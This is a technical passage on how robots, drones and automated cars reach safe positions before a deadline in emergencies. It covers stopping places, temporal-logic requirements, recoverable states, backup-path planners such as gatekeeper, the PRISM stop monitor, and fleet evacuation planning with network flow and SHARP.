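The listing does not describe what robots outside the zones do. They might stop, carry on working, or drive into a zone that others are leaving. Operators who use the module should find out which happens and include it in their drills. Robots outside the zones should at least stay out of them and off the routes the others need.

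An evacuation zone mainly keeps robots out of people's way. A robot that leaves an escape aisle could still stop in front of a fire extinguisher in the next one. The company's safety advice, *In case of fire*, recommends a contingency plan for robots failing or stopping in front of emergency exits, fire extinguishers or first aid equipment. The simplest way to follow this advice would be to include those places in evacuation zones too.

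The add-on has a single digital input, so it can register that the alarm is sounding but presumably not which detector set it off. It could not by itself choose between two responses as the sample plan for the grid does. If the fire is where the robots normally wait, they may drive towards it.

### Stopping places on roads

Cars have a wider choice of stopping places. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, cite a 2024 BSI report that ranks these places by risk. Designated parking areas have the lowest risk, followed by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. A stop that completely blocks traffic has the highest. BSI adjusts the ranking for the shape of the road, the weather, the traffic, and the passengers or cargo on board, because a quiet side road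 may well be safer than a hard shoulder next to fast lorries.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the standard ISO 23793, classifies the manoeuvre instead of the place. For a Type 1 stop, a straight stop, the car needs little more than its brakes. For a Type 2 stop, an in-lane stop, it must also steer to follow its lane. A car that brakes from 90 km/h at 4 m/s² travels 78 metres before it stops. If it goes straight on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up about 6 metres to one side, which is more than the width of a lane.

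Types 1 and 2 both end in a traffic lane. ISO puts stops on the road shoulder in a separate group, and this part of the standard has requirements and tests only for those two types. Passing the tests does not show that a car can reach anywhere better than its own lane.

Under the standard's more ambitious general principles, the aim is to stop the car "in the safest achievable way", which may not be the quickest. The car can change to another type of manoeuvre partway through, which would help if it headed for the shoulder and found it blocked. It may also break traffic rules to reduce risk. Once the manoeuvre has started, the driving system cannot return to normal operation automatically.

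A car that can reach the side of the road still needs a suitable place to stop. García and colleagues compare three options for motorways. The hard shoulder is the most widely available but the riskiest, because it is right beside the traffic. An emergency refuge lane is a row of parking slots on the far side of the shoulder. A safe harbour is a small car park, usually between the exit and entrance ramps of a junction, with a barrier protecting it from the main road.

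To find out how long a refuge slot should be, García and colleagues had three drivers pull in ahead of a parked car, ten times at each of three speeds. Each car needed 9.8 to 10.7 metres at 10 km/h and 12.4 to 12.9 metres at 30 km/h, so they recommend a minimum of 13 metres. They acknowledge that a driverless car with failing sensors may need more room than these fault-free cars with human drivers.

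The capacity of a safe harbour comes from geometry, not from trials. Let $L$ be the distance in metres between the point where the exit ramp leaves the road and the point where the entrance ramp joins it. If both ramps curve with a radius of 50 metres, the curves take up 60 metres of this distance, and the space for slowing down and speeding up takes another 45. The cars park at an angle on both sides of a central lane, with each stall taking up 2.9 metres of its length. The number of stalls is therefore

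$$n = 2\left\lfloor \frac{L - 105}{2.9} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Gentler ramps leave less room, as the calculated capacities for one direction of travel show.

| Distance between ramps | Ramp radius 50 m | Ramp radius 100 m | Ramp radius 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 m | 12 stalls | None | None |
| 150 m | 30 | 12 | None |
| 200 m | 64 | 46 | 20 |
| 250 m | 100 | 80 | 54 |

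García and colleagues estimate that a refuge lane in the same 125 metres would hold about seven cars, and advise against safe harbours where the ramps are that close together.

Whether seven slots are enough depends on how often cars arrive and how long they stay. Suppose three cars per hour need a slot, at random times, and each waits two hours for a recovery truck. On average they would fill six slots if there were always room. Standard queuing theory gives a 19% chance that all seven slots are taken when a car needs one, compared with about 1% for 12 slots. A sudden snowstorm would be much worse, because many cars would need to stop at once. García and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much capacity roads will need.

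A safe harbour also helps only if the car can reach it. For a car that can barely drive, García and colleagues consider the hard shoulder the best option, even though it is the riskiest of the three places to stop. Their safe harbours are still designs, and many road standards do not allow the extra ramp access points they would need.

### Places chosen beforehand and places found at the time

People choose holding areas and refuge lanes in advance, and can inspect them, keep them clear and tell the fire service where they are. But these places may be too far away, full or on fire when a machine needs them. A machine can often find somewhere closer at the time and use its sensors to check the place's current condition, but nobody will have inspected it, and searching uses up time before the deadline.

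Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, propose a compromise called FORTRESS, which they tested mainly on drones. Engineers describe a kind of place in words, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". During normal flight, the drone occasionally sends a camera image to a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret pictures and text together, and the model marks points in the image that match the description. The drone uses its depth measurements to convert these points into positions in space and stores them, so it already has a list of candidates when a monitor raises the alarm.

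FORTRESS also prepares a way to recognise danger. Another AI model lists what could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature". A text embedding model then turns each danger $\phi$, and a description $\omega$ of the objects near a given point, into lists of numbers $e_\phi$ and $e_\omega$. The distance between them is

$$d(\omega,\phi) = 1 - \frac{e_\omega \cdot e_\phi}{\lVert e_\omega \rVert\,\lVert e_\phi \rVert}.$$

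The point counts as unsafe if this distance is below a threshold $\Delta_\phi$. Ganai and colleagues set the threshold so that only a small share of descriptions known to be safe fall below it. The method therefore needs no examples of accidents. In one example, it accepts a ladder but rejects a person standing on a ladder.

After the alarm, the drone plans a path that avoids every unsafe point and ends at a stored place. If it finds no such path, it tries another place.

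Storing the candidates before an alarm saves a lot of time. On the drone's hardware, asking for landing places took 5.8 seconds on average, listing the dangers took at least 3.7, and setting the thresholds took at least 3.9. After the alarm, the danger check took about a hundredth of a second and the path planner took 1.3 seconds. Running all five steps in sequence after the alarm would take nearly 15 seconds, and a drone flying at 5 metres per second would cover more than 70 metres in that time. With the stored results, it would cover 6 or 7 metres.

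The danger check was fairly accurate, but its accuracy depended heavily on the embedding model. Ganai and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe descriptions the check caught and the share of safe ones it accepted. The best embedding model for each test scored 0.97 on invented descriptions for boats, 0.90 on those for road vehicles, and 0.90 on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. In the construction room, the best model missed 18% of the unsafe descriptions, while the model that had done best on road vehicles missed 49%.

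Ganai and colleagues also asked slower reasoning models the question directly. One of these, OpenAI's o4-mini, identified every unsafe description from the construction room but rejected 30% of the safe ones. Its balanced accuracy was lower, at 0.85, but it might be the better choice for a drone with several roofs available, because wrongly rejecting a good roof does much less harm than landing on a burning one. It would have to check the roofs before the alarm, when there is time.

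In a simulated city, FORTRESS planned safe landings on buildings more often than versions of two earlier methods. It also worked on a real drone, though the drone got its position from a motion capture system, which would not be available over a city. The vision-language model sometimes proposed unsafe places near people or cars, or tight spots that would be hard to land on. The models in these tests are now one or two generations old, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

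Some limitations would remain even with better models. FORTRESS keeps a fixed distance from each danger and does not allow for wind or moving obstacles. An empty, flat roof might be a hospital's helicopter pad, which is safe for the drone only until an air ambulance needs to land. To rule that out, the drone would need to know what people use the roof for, which a camera may not show.

A stored place can also become unsafe if somebody walks onto the roof after the last query. The danger check after the alarm may catch this, but only if the drone can detect the person from its current position. In a warehouse, it may be best to send robots to a designated holding area and keep a few stored places in reserve, in case smoke reaches the holding area before they do.

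## Reaching a safe position before the deadline

A holding area that meets every condition for a safe position is still useless if, when the alarm sounds, the robot is too far away to reach it before the deadline. To guarantee that the robot arrives in time, designers therefore have to control where it is before the alarm, which affects all of its normal work.

### Where deadlines come from

Many deadlines exist because the hazard grows. If a fire starts in an airliner's cargo hold over an ocean, the suppression system can contain it only for a limited time, and the aeroplane has to land before that time runs out. The US Code of Federal Regulations section *Considering time-limited systems in planning ETOPS alternates* (2011) covers flights far from a suitable airport, known as ETOPS flights. An airline may not count an airport as a diversion airport if flying there would take longer than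 the approved time of the aeroplane's most limited system, including fire suppression, minus 15 minutes. If that system is approved for 195 minutes, the airport must be within 180 minutes' flying time. This flying time assumes one failed engine and still air, so the 15 minutes have to cover any delay from a headwind.

The deadline can be earlier than the hazard alone would require if people will need the space sooner. For example, people need the escape aisle about a minute after the alarm.

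A battery sets a deadline that approaches even when no alarm has gone off. Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints*, treat battery charge as an example of a budget. The amount used, $b$, grows at a rate that depends on what the machine is doing. It must never exceed a limit $B$, and it resets when the machine reaches a place to renew the resource, such as a charging station. In their simulation, the budget is the error in a drone's estimate of its position. The drone has no satellite navigation, so it has to return to visual landmarks to correct the estimate.

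The law can also set a deadline. But California's two-minute rule applies only to the instruction to leave, so designers still have to work out when the cars must be gone.

If several deadlines apply, the earliest one counts:

$$T = \min(T_{\mathrm{hazard}},\, T_{\mathrm{people}},\, T_{\mathrm{battery}},\, T_{\mathrm{law}}).$$

A robot with 40 seconds of charge left has at most 40 seconds, even if the fire plan allows 60.

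### Stating the requirement exactly

In words, the requirement is that whenever the alarm sounds, the robot reaches a safe position within $T$ seconds. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time, makes this precise. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe a common "response pattern", in which one event is always eventually followed by another. "Eventually" sets no limit, so a robot that arrived next week would satisfy it. Some logics allow a time limit:

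$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{alarm} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,\text{safe}).$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times" and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}$ means "at some point within the next $T$ seconds".

This formula still allows the robot to run somebody over on the way, or to drive into the holding area and straight out again. The "until" operator $\mathbf{U}$, which Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define for signals in continuous time, can close both gaps:

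$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{alarm} \rightarrow (\text{no accident}\;\mathbf{U}_{[0,T]}\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,S]}\,\text{safe})\big).$$

After an alarm, the robot must reach a safe position within $T$ seconds without an accident, and then stay safe for $S$ seconds.

Promising that a safe position is always reachable is different from promising that the robot will reach one. The first promise concerns what the robot could do, and linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot express it. An LTL formula describes a single sequence of events, and a system satisfies the formula if every sequence it can produce does. A short proof from the computer scientist Mike Gordon's lecture slides also works with two robots. Robot A is in an aisle, and at each step it can either stay there or move to the holding area for good. Robot B can only stay in the aisle. Because A could also stay in the aisle forever, any LTL formula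 that is true of everything A might do is also true of B. But A can always reach the holding area and B never can, so no LTL formula can mean "can always reach the holding area".

Branching-time logic can express the promise that safety always remains reachable because it treats the future as a tree of possibilities. In computation tree logic, the promise is written $\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,\text{safe}$, which means that at every point on every path ($\mathbf{A}$), at least one continuation ($\mathbf{E}$) leads to safety.

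This guarantee is weak on its own. It holds for robot A even if A never leaves the aisle, and even if A's only route is open only when everyone happens to step aside. *Proving Possibility Properties* (2016) raises a general doubt about such statements, asking what use it is to know that a letter q might appear on a screen when one could prove that a q does appear whenever somebody types it.

On a day without an alarm, a robot satisfies the timed formula however far it strays, because nothing has triggered the requirement. Logs from a thousand such days therefore do not show that the robot would have reached a safe position in time. To find out, engineers have to ask, for each moment, what would have happened if the alarm had sounded then, which means considering branches that the robot did not take. Probabilistic versions of branching-time logic can express the requirement that, from every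 state the robot can get into, the fallback must succeed within $T$ seconds with at least a given probability.

### Recoverable states

That probability has a standard form, which control engineers call reach-avoid. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of safe positions and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. If the fallback starts in state $x$, its probability of success is

$$V_T(x) = \Pr\big(\text{for some } t \le T,\; x_t \in \mathcal{S} \text{ and } x_s \notin \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } s \le t \;\big|\; x_0 = x\big).$$

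The state is recoverable if $V_T(x) \geq p$, where $p$ is the required probability. Sun and colleagues use the same formula for a humanoid's emergency stop, with a stable posture as the target instead of a location.

Another approach replaces the probability with a worst case. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give each possible journey a score. Let $r$ be positive when the machine is in the target and $q$ positive while it is somewhere permitted. If the journey starts at time $t$ and the deadline falls at clock time $t_D$, the score is

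$$J = \max_{s \in [t,\,t_D]} \min\Big\{ r(x(s),s),\; \min_{\tau \in [t,s]} q(x(\tau),\tau) \Big\}.$$

The score is positive only if the machine reaches the target by the deadline and stays within permitted areas on the way. The method then calculates the best score the controller can achieve under the worst possible disturbance. Both $r$ and $q$ can change with time, so they can represent spreading smoke or a fire door that closes after 30 seconds.

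The worst-case guarantee is stronger than a probabilistic one, but it may be impossible to give in a building full of people. Somebody could stand in the doorway of the holding area for the whole minute, so no state outside the area would count as recoverable. A probabilistic guarantee avoids this problem but requires an estimate of how people behave during an alarm.

Whether a state is recoverable also depends on the fallback. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) define the recoverable set for a particular backup policy and note that a poor policy shrinks it. For example, a robot in a dead-end aisle too narrow to turn round in may be recoverable if it can reverse, but is not if it can only drive forwards.

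If the alarm sounds at time $t$, the fallback starts from the robot's current state $x(t)$, and the promise holds only if that state is recoverable. Nobody knows $t$ in advance, so the robot's state must be recoverable whenever an alarm could sound. This restricts normal operation and makes it somewhat less efficient, even if no alarm ever sounds.

Airlines already plan flights around how long it would take to reach a safe position. Under *AC 120-42B* (2008), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, an airline must meet special requirements for every twin-engine flight whose planned route includes a point more than 60 minutes' flying time on one engine from an adequate airport. The requirements apply even though engines rarely fail.

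Being recoverable most of the time is not enough. A robot that is recoverable for 99% of an eight-hour shift is unrecoverable for nearly five minutes. If it spends those minutes beside the battery chargers, where a fire is more likely to start, the chance that it is unrecoverable when the alarm sounds may be well above 1%.

### Storing a way out before each move

Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive planning, which responds after an event, from proactive planning, which keeps a workable response available for each possible event. If a neighbouring car might cut in, a proactive planner follows a path from which it can still either continue or slow down. Zheng and colleagues find that designers mostly handle internal faults reactively. A purely reactive robot would start looking for a route only when the alarm sounded, and might find none short enough to reach a safe position before the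 deadline.

Calculating every recoverable state exactly is too slow for most machines, so planners often check one path at a time. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes gatekeeper, a program that sits between a machine's planner and its controls. The planner proposes the next stretch of normal work. Gatekeeper adds a backup path from some point on that stretch to a place where the machine can safely stay, then simulates the combined path. If the combined path is safe, the machine commits to it. Otherwise, the machine keeps following the last path it committed to, which also ends somewhere safe.

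The guarantee follows by induction. The first path is safe, and each later step either keeps the current path or replaces it with another safe one. The simulation only has to cover a limited time, because the machine already has a controller that can keep it in the final position indefinitely.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies a similar rule to cars whose view is blocked. The car follows an optimistic plan only if, at the next step, it will still have a fallback path that is safe as long as other road users obey traffic rules. A driver who runs a red light could therefore make the fallback path unsafe.

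Some of these methods are unsuitable for sudden alarms without a further condition. Kim and colleagues compare gatekeeper with model predictive shielding, which allows a move only if the machine could switch to its backup at the next update. Gatekeeper also allows a move if only a later switch would work. In a simulated hallway, an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passed through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and the robot could avoid it by moving into a pocket at the side. The robot kept retreating to the pocket under model predictive shielding and never reached its goal, while under gatekeeper it retreated once and then went on to the goal. The normal controller ran for 87.5% of the steps under gatekeeper and 55.3% under model predictive shielding.

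Gatekeeper's flexibility works well when the robot can predict an obstacle's movements. But an alarm might sound before it is safe to switch to the backup. In the hallway test, gatekeeper could plan up to 10 seconds of normal movement followed by a 12-second backup, so the robot might need 22 seconds to reach safety.

Designers could keep most of the flexibility by limiting the length of each path. If $T_S$ is the time until the switch and $T_B$ is the time the backup takes, every path should satisfy

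$$T_S + T_B \leq T$$

when the robot commits to it. If the alarm then sounds partway along, the robot accepts no new proposals, stays on its path and arrives in time. With a 15-second deadline and a 12-second backup, it could plan at most 3 seconds of normal movement before the switch.

Cherenson and colleagues add the budget to gatekeeper's check, so the drone commits to a path only if it can reach a renewal place before the budget runs out. Their algorithm builds a tree of routes from each known renewal place, which gives the drone an efficient way back from many points. Their proof assumes that the area known to be safe never shrinks as the drone explores. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed landscape but not for a burning warehouse, where smoke can block an aisle that was clear a minute earlier. A warehouse robot should therefore recheck its stored path whenever conditions change.

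If no path passes the check and none is in reserve, the usual last resort is to brake. *AutoAgent0* (2026) and *Mosaic* (2026), two designs for driverless cars, both verify their preferred paths but allow the final braking without the same check. The car has to do something, but the guarantee doesn't cover this braking. Zhong and colleagues avoid this gap with a verified stop, but trying their other fallbacks in turn takes time. At 1.5 m/s, a robot that spends 10 seconds replanning can travel 15 metres less before the deadline.

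### The 60-metre limit

In the warehouse, the robots have 60 seconds to reach the holding area. Suppose the signal takes 5 seconds to reach them and the designers keep 15 seconds as a margin. This leaves 40 seconds for driving, so the greatest distance a robot can cover at 1.5 m/s is

$$d = v\,(T - t_{\mathrm{signal}} - t_{\mathrm{margin}}) = 1.5 \times (60 - 5 - 15) = 60 \text{ metres}.$$

During normal operation, every robot must therefore stay within 60 metres of a free safe position. This is the distance along the aisles, so a robot may be too far away even if the holding area is just behind the next shelf. If a pallet blocks the only safe position within range, the robot can no longer reach safety before the deadline, even if it hasn't moved.

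A robot might keep driving away from the holding area during the 5 seconds before the signal arrives. As long as it stays within 60 metres, it will still be within range when it gets the signal. The margin has to cover turning round, slowing for corners and waiting for people, so a person blocking the way for 10 seconds uses up two-thirds of it. Queues at the doorway need a separate calculation.

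Suppose the far end of an aisle is 90 metres from the nearest safe position. Driving there takes 60 seconds, and the signal delay and the margin bring the total to 80 seconds. The designers could change several things.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the margin | Range rises to 82.5 metres, which is still too short |
| Drive faster | The robot needs 2.25 m/s, with 2.25 times the kinetic energy |
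| Extend the deadline to 80 seconds | Works only if people can wait 20 seconds longer for the aisle |
| Keep robots out of the last 30 metres | Works at once, but people or other machines must do the work there |
| Add a safe position at the far end | No point in the aisle is more than 45 metres from safety |

A second safe position is the best solution if there is room for one. It shortens the longest drive to 30 seconds, and smoke is less likely to block the way to both positions than to one. Until the second position is ready, the designers can keep the robots out of the last 30 metres. Driving faster is the worst option because the robots would be at their fastest among people hurrying to leave. A 300 kg robot would have about 760 joules of kinetic energy instead of 340.

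The limit should also reflect how fast each robot can really go. A robot that slows to 1 m/s with a heavy load has a range of only 40 metres.

### PRISM, a monitor for humanoid robots

Whether a walking robot can stop safely depends on its posture, its speed and what it is touching, so it can't be judged from a single distance. In March 2026, Sun and colleagues published PRISM, a method for training a neural network to estimate the probability of a safe stop from the robot's current state. They tested it on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 movable joints, while the robot took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down.

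The fallback always ends in the same standing posture, with the arms raised. Sun and colleagues trained the fallback controller to reach this posture from any starting state, but the controller has no information about nearby objects.

To train the monitor, the researchers needed examples of states from which the stop succeeds or fails. Failed stops could wreck a real robot, and nobody can place a robot into an arbitrary mid-stride state. So they recorded the robot's states during normal work, loaded them into a simulator and started the fallback from each one. They labelled a state safe if the simulated robot reached the target posture without falling or hitting anything, and unsafe otherwise. They ran one stop per state in the simulation tests, because repeated stops nearly always ended the same way.

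Most states from ordinary work are easy to classify, so PRISM concentrates on the difficult ones. After each round of training, it measures the monitor's errors on a set of known examples and identifies the kinds of states with the largest errors. It then draws new states from the mixture

$$p_{\mathrm{mix}}(x) = (1-\beta)\,p_{\mathrm{nom}}(x) + \beta\,p_{\mathrm{imp}}(x),$$

where $p_{\mathrm{nom}}$ is the distribution of states in normal work, $p_{\mathrm{imp}}$ covers only the difficult ones, and $\beta$ sets the balance. In practice, it takes closely spaced samples from the difficult parts of each run and widely spaced samples from the rest.

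| Test | Sampling | Runs used | States labelled | Safe states correct | Unsafe states correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real robot | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

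The most dangerous error is to classify an unsafe state as safe. In simulation, PRISM made this error for 12.1% of unsafe states, compared with 21.7% for even sampling with about as many labels. Part of the improvement may come from more varied states, since PRISM drew its states from 54 runs and even sampling used only 30. Sampling evenly from all 54 runs was slightly more accurate than PRISM but needed 71% more labels, so PRISM's main benefit is that it saves simulation time.

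Sun and colleagues could make the monitor more cautious by changing its decision threshold. At the most cautious setting in simulation, it recognised 99.4% of unsafe states but only 62% of safe ones. They argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, a grade of reliability in industrial safety standards. This is too optimistic, because the grade covers the whole safety system, including its sensors and motors, and the monitor recognised only 94.1% of unsafe states in the real-robot test.

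The monitor also missed more unsafe states when the simulated friction was higher than usual, recognising 74.7% of them instead of 88.8%. The robot's feet gripped when they would normally have slipped a little, and the sudden stop tipped the robot over the edge of its feet. A warehouse that changed its floor coating might therefore have to retrain the monitor.

The real-robot test used five held-out runs. The labels still came from simulated stops, so the test measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator on states from a real robot. It does not measure how often the G1 would really have fallen or hit something.

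About 35% of the states sampled evenly from the real robot's runs were unsafe to stop in. If the five test runs had the same share, then of every 100 states, the monitor would flag 33 of the 35 unsafe ones and about 19 of the 65 safe ones. A robot that stopped at every flag would stop in more than half of its states and could hardly do its job.

The fixed posture probably causes much of this. In simulation, the stop usually failed because the robot's upper body hit something while its legs stood still, and the risk was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object. A fallback that first withdrew the hands might make many of these states recoverable. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar recovery movement, which would bring the robot to a state from which it can stop. They leave emergency behaviours with several stages to future work.

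The monitor is also specific to one task in one known environment. If somebody moved the cart, the old labels might be wrong, and a new task would need new simulations. Even a perfect monitor would predict only whether the robot can stop safely, not whether it would then be in anyone's way.

### Triggering the fallback early

Besides advising on a stop that someone else has ordered, a monitor can start the fallback itself while the fallback is still likely to work. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, the robot stops when the estimated probability of success falls below the required level, but by then the stop is already less reliable than required. If the required probability is 0.95, the monitor might trigger the fallback when the estimate falls to 0.98, to allow for delays and estimation errors.

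The same applies to distance. Suppose a warehouse robot is driving away from its only safe position at 1.5 m/s, takes one second to react and brakes at 1 m/s². It travels another 2.6 metres before it stops, so to stop within 60 metres of the safe position, it has to start reacting by the time it is 57.4 metres away, even though no alarm has sounded.

Triggering the backup early can also do harm. Kim and colleagues simulated a car in a clear lane whose backup was to move to another lane. Model predictive shielding made the car change lanes unnecessarily because its safety check tested whether the backup would work, not whether the car could continue in its lane. With gatekeeper, the car continued straight.

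Similarly, a humanoid reaching into a cart may be unable to stop safely for a second or two but able to do so again once it has finished the grasp. Stopping early could cause the collision that the monitor predicts. But if the robot is losing its balance, waiting makes things worse. The monitor therefore needs to predict what will happen both if normal work continues and if the robot stops. When an alarm sounds during a grasp, the robot should finish or undo the movement before stopping, provided the deadline allows it. PRISM estimates only the outcome of stopping, and Sun and colleagues have not yet connected it to the software that would trigger the stop.

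## Moving many agents to safety at once

Keeping every robot within 60 metres of the holding area is not enough for a fleet, because the robots have to share the doorway. Suppose the doorway lets one robot through every 5 seconds, and the first robot gets there 10 seconds after the alarm. If the others queue behind it without gaps, robot number $k$ passes at

$$t_k = 10 + 5(k-1) \text{ seconds}.$$

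The twelfth robot passes at 65 seconds and misses the 60-second deadline. The fleet as a whole was therefore not in a recoverable state, even though any of the twelve robots could have met the deadline alone.

With a second identical doorway and six robots going to each, the last robot gets through at 35 seconds instead of 65. Driving faster helps much less because it can shorten only the first 10 seconds. The other 55 come from the gap between robots, which depends on how closely they can safely follow each other through the opening. With one doorway, that gap would have to shrink to about 4.5 seconds to meet the deadline.

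These figures leave no margin. If the designers keep the 15-second margin they used for the 60-metre limit, the robots have to be through by 45 seconds, and only eight can get through one doorway in that time. The warehouse therefore needs to limit how many robots work in the area each doorway serves, as well as how far away they go.

### Time-expanded networks

Real floor plans have junctions, several exits and aisles too narrow for two robots, so a simple formula rarely works for them. A time-expanded network can handle these features by treating the robots' movement as flow through pipes.

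The planner divides the floor into places and the time into equal steps, then copies the map once for each step from 0 to $T$. It links each place in one copy to the same place in the next copy, for a robot that waits, and to each neighbouring place, for a robot that moves. Each place in each copy may hold only one robot. *Solving Simultaneous Target Assignment and Path Planning Efficiently with Time-Independent Execution* (2021) describes the usual way to enforce this limit, which is to split every place into an entrance and an exit joined by a link that can carry only one robot. An additional construction stops two neighbouring robots from swapping places by driving through each other. The planner also adds a source linked to every robot's starting place in the first copy, and a sink linked from every safe position in the last.

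The planner then calculates the maximum flow from source to sink. If the flow equals the number of robots, they can all reach safety by step $T$, and each unit of flow traces a route for one robot. If it is smaller, no plan can get them all to safety in time.

For example, two robots stand at A and B, both next to a doorway D. Two safe positions, S1 and S2, lie just beyond the doorway. Either robot alone could reach safety in two steps. With $T = 2$, every route has to use D at step 1, and D holds only one robot, so the maximum flow is 1. With $T = 3$, one robot can use D at step 1 and the other at step 2, so the maximum flow is 2.

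| Step | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B |
| 1 | D | B (waits) |
| 2 | S1 | D |
| 3 | S1 | S2 |

If each step lasts 5 seconds, the warehouse doorway works the same way. Robots can pass through it at steps 2 to 12, so at most 11 get through before the deadline.

### When any robot can take any place

Yu and LaValle (2012), in *Multi-agent Path Planning and Network Flow*, proved that a plan always exists if the map is connected, there is a safe position for each robot, and it doesn't matter which robot goes where. If $n$ is the number of robots and $\ell$ is the greatest distance from any starting place to any safe position, the last robot arrives within

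$$n + \ell - 1 \text{ steps}.$$

In the small case this gives $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$, which is exactly how long the robots need.

The proof begins by pairing robots with safe positions so that the total distance is as short as possible. No two routes can then run in opposite directions along the same stretch of aisle, because the two robots could shorten the total by exchanging destinations and avoiding that stretch. A similar argument rules out routes that form a circle. At least one safe position therefore lies on no other robot's route, so a robot can park there without blocking the others. The planner sends a robot there first, and the same argument applies to the remaining robots. The $n$ robots set off one step apart, so the last one starts $n-1$ steps late. It then drives at most $\ell$ steps.

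The formula gives a safe upper limit, but many fleets can finish sooner. To find the fastest plan, the planner tries different values of $T$ and calculates the maximum flow for each. The computing time grows only moderately with the size of the map. The method assumes that all robots move at the same speed and keep to the timetable.

If nobody knows how long the exits will stay usable, Yu and LaValle suggest getting as many robots out as possible at each step, giving priority to the earliest steps. When robots can drive on and leave the exit free, a single plan can do this and also minimize both the average and the last arrival time. When each robot stays where it arrives, the same rule can force the last robot to take an arbitrarily long detour. Robots should therefore drive well past the exit instead of parking just beyond it.

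Planning is much harder when each robot has a fixed destination. Suppose a one-lane aisle has a safe position at each end and two robots in the middle. Both robots are soon safe if each takes the nearer end, but if each has to reach the far end, they block each other and neither can reach its destination, however long the deadline. The planner can't swap fixed destinations between robots, so it has to treat each robot as a separate flow through the same network. Yu and LaValle note that deciding whether such a fleet can finish within a given number of steps is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every map.

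In *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Deadlines*, Ma, Wagner and colleagues (2018) proved that even a partial evacuation is hard to plan in general. They studied how to get as many robots as possible to their own destinations in time, for example from a dangerous area to a shelter, and their proof uses cases with a deadline of only three steps. These results concern the worst case, so a planner may still solve a warehouse with twelve robots quickly. Even so, letting robots take any free place in an emergency is usually the better design.

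### Reserving a way home

Fixed places still have one practical advantage, since each robot's destination is set before anything goes wrong. *Fixed-Haven Reservation for Online Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Dense Warehouses* (Hirayama, Yoshida and colleagues, August 2026) presents a planner called SHARP that is built on this idea. Each robot has its own "Haven", normally its starting place, which no other robot may enter.

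During normal work, every busy robot has a reserved, collision-free route to its pickup point, then to its delivery point, and then to its Haven. After the delivery, it keeps the reservation for the final leg. It can accept a new job on the way to its Haven, but only once the planner has found a complete new route that also ends there.

SHARP guarantees that the fleet completes every job in finite time if new jobs eventually stop arriving. The pickup and delivery points must all lie in one connected area outside the Havens, and each robot must be able to get home from anywhere in that area without crossing another Haven. If the planner stops assigning jobs, the robots all follow their reserved routes home, which clears the floor so that any remaining job can be completed.

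Clearing the floor this way is close to an evacuation, but it has no deadline. A robot with a slow delivery left would finish it first. To meet a 60-second deadline, the planner would also have to reserve routes that skip unfinished work, and accept a job only if the whole fleet could always get home in time by those routes. Hirayama and colleagues did not test such a rule.

In simulations of 5 to 30 robots on four kinds of map, with 100 runs for each combination of fleet size and workload, SHARP completed all the jobs in every run. Three established planners also did so on a standard warehouse map with plenty of room, but none was fully reliable on a tree-like map with single-lane aisles and dead ends. Altogether, 9,911 runs of the other planners went 1,000 steps without progress.

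On the standard map, SHARP did not reduce throughput. Hirayama and colleagues compared it with Token Passing, in which robots take turns choosing jobs, and with a version of Token Passing in which each robot must go home between jobs. The results are averages for 30 robots under the heaviest workload.

| Planner | Last delivery (steps) | Average time from order to delivery (steps) | Computing time (seconds) |
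|---|---|---|---|
| Token Passing | 702 | 181 | 4.5 |
| Token Passing with return home | 1,512 | 579 | 8.8 |
| SHARP | 674 | 174 | 7.6 |

Going home between jobs slows the fleet, while reserving the route home mainly adds computing time. On the tree-like map, SHARP and the version with return home both completed every job. SHARP needed 19 to 20 times as much computing time, but its robots took about three-quarters as long to finish the jobs. When Hirayama and colleagues stopped SHARP's robots from accepting jobs on the way home, the fleet took 53% longer to finish on that map.

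Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, found a similar pattern with CGAR, a planner that AI coding agents wrote for warehouses of the automation company KNAPP. CGAR permits a movement only if it has a plan to return the whole fleet to a set of parking spots afterwards. There is at least one more spot than robots, so the robots can shuffle round like the tiles of a sliding puzzle. The first version applied this rule so rigidly that the robots moved almost one at a time and completed almost no orders. The final version handled 775 orders an hour in a simulation with 65 robots, compared with 488 for KNAPP's own tuned system.

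CGAR's stored recovery plan also has no deadline. A designer could reject any movement whose recovery plan would take longer than 60 seconds, though this would probably reduce the extra output.

### What breaks the plan

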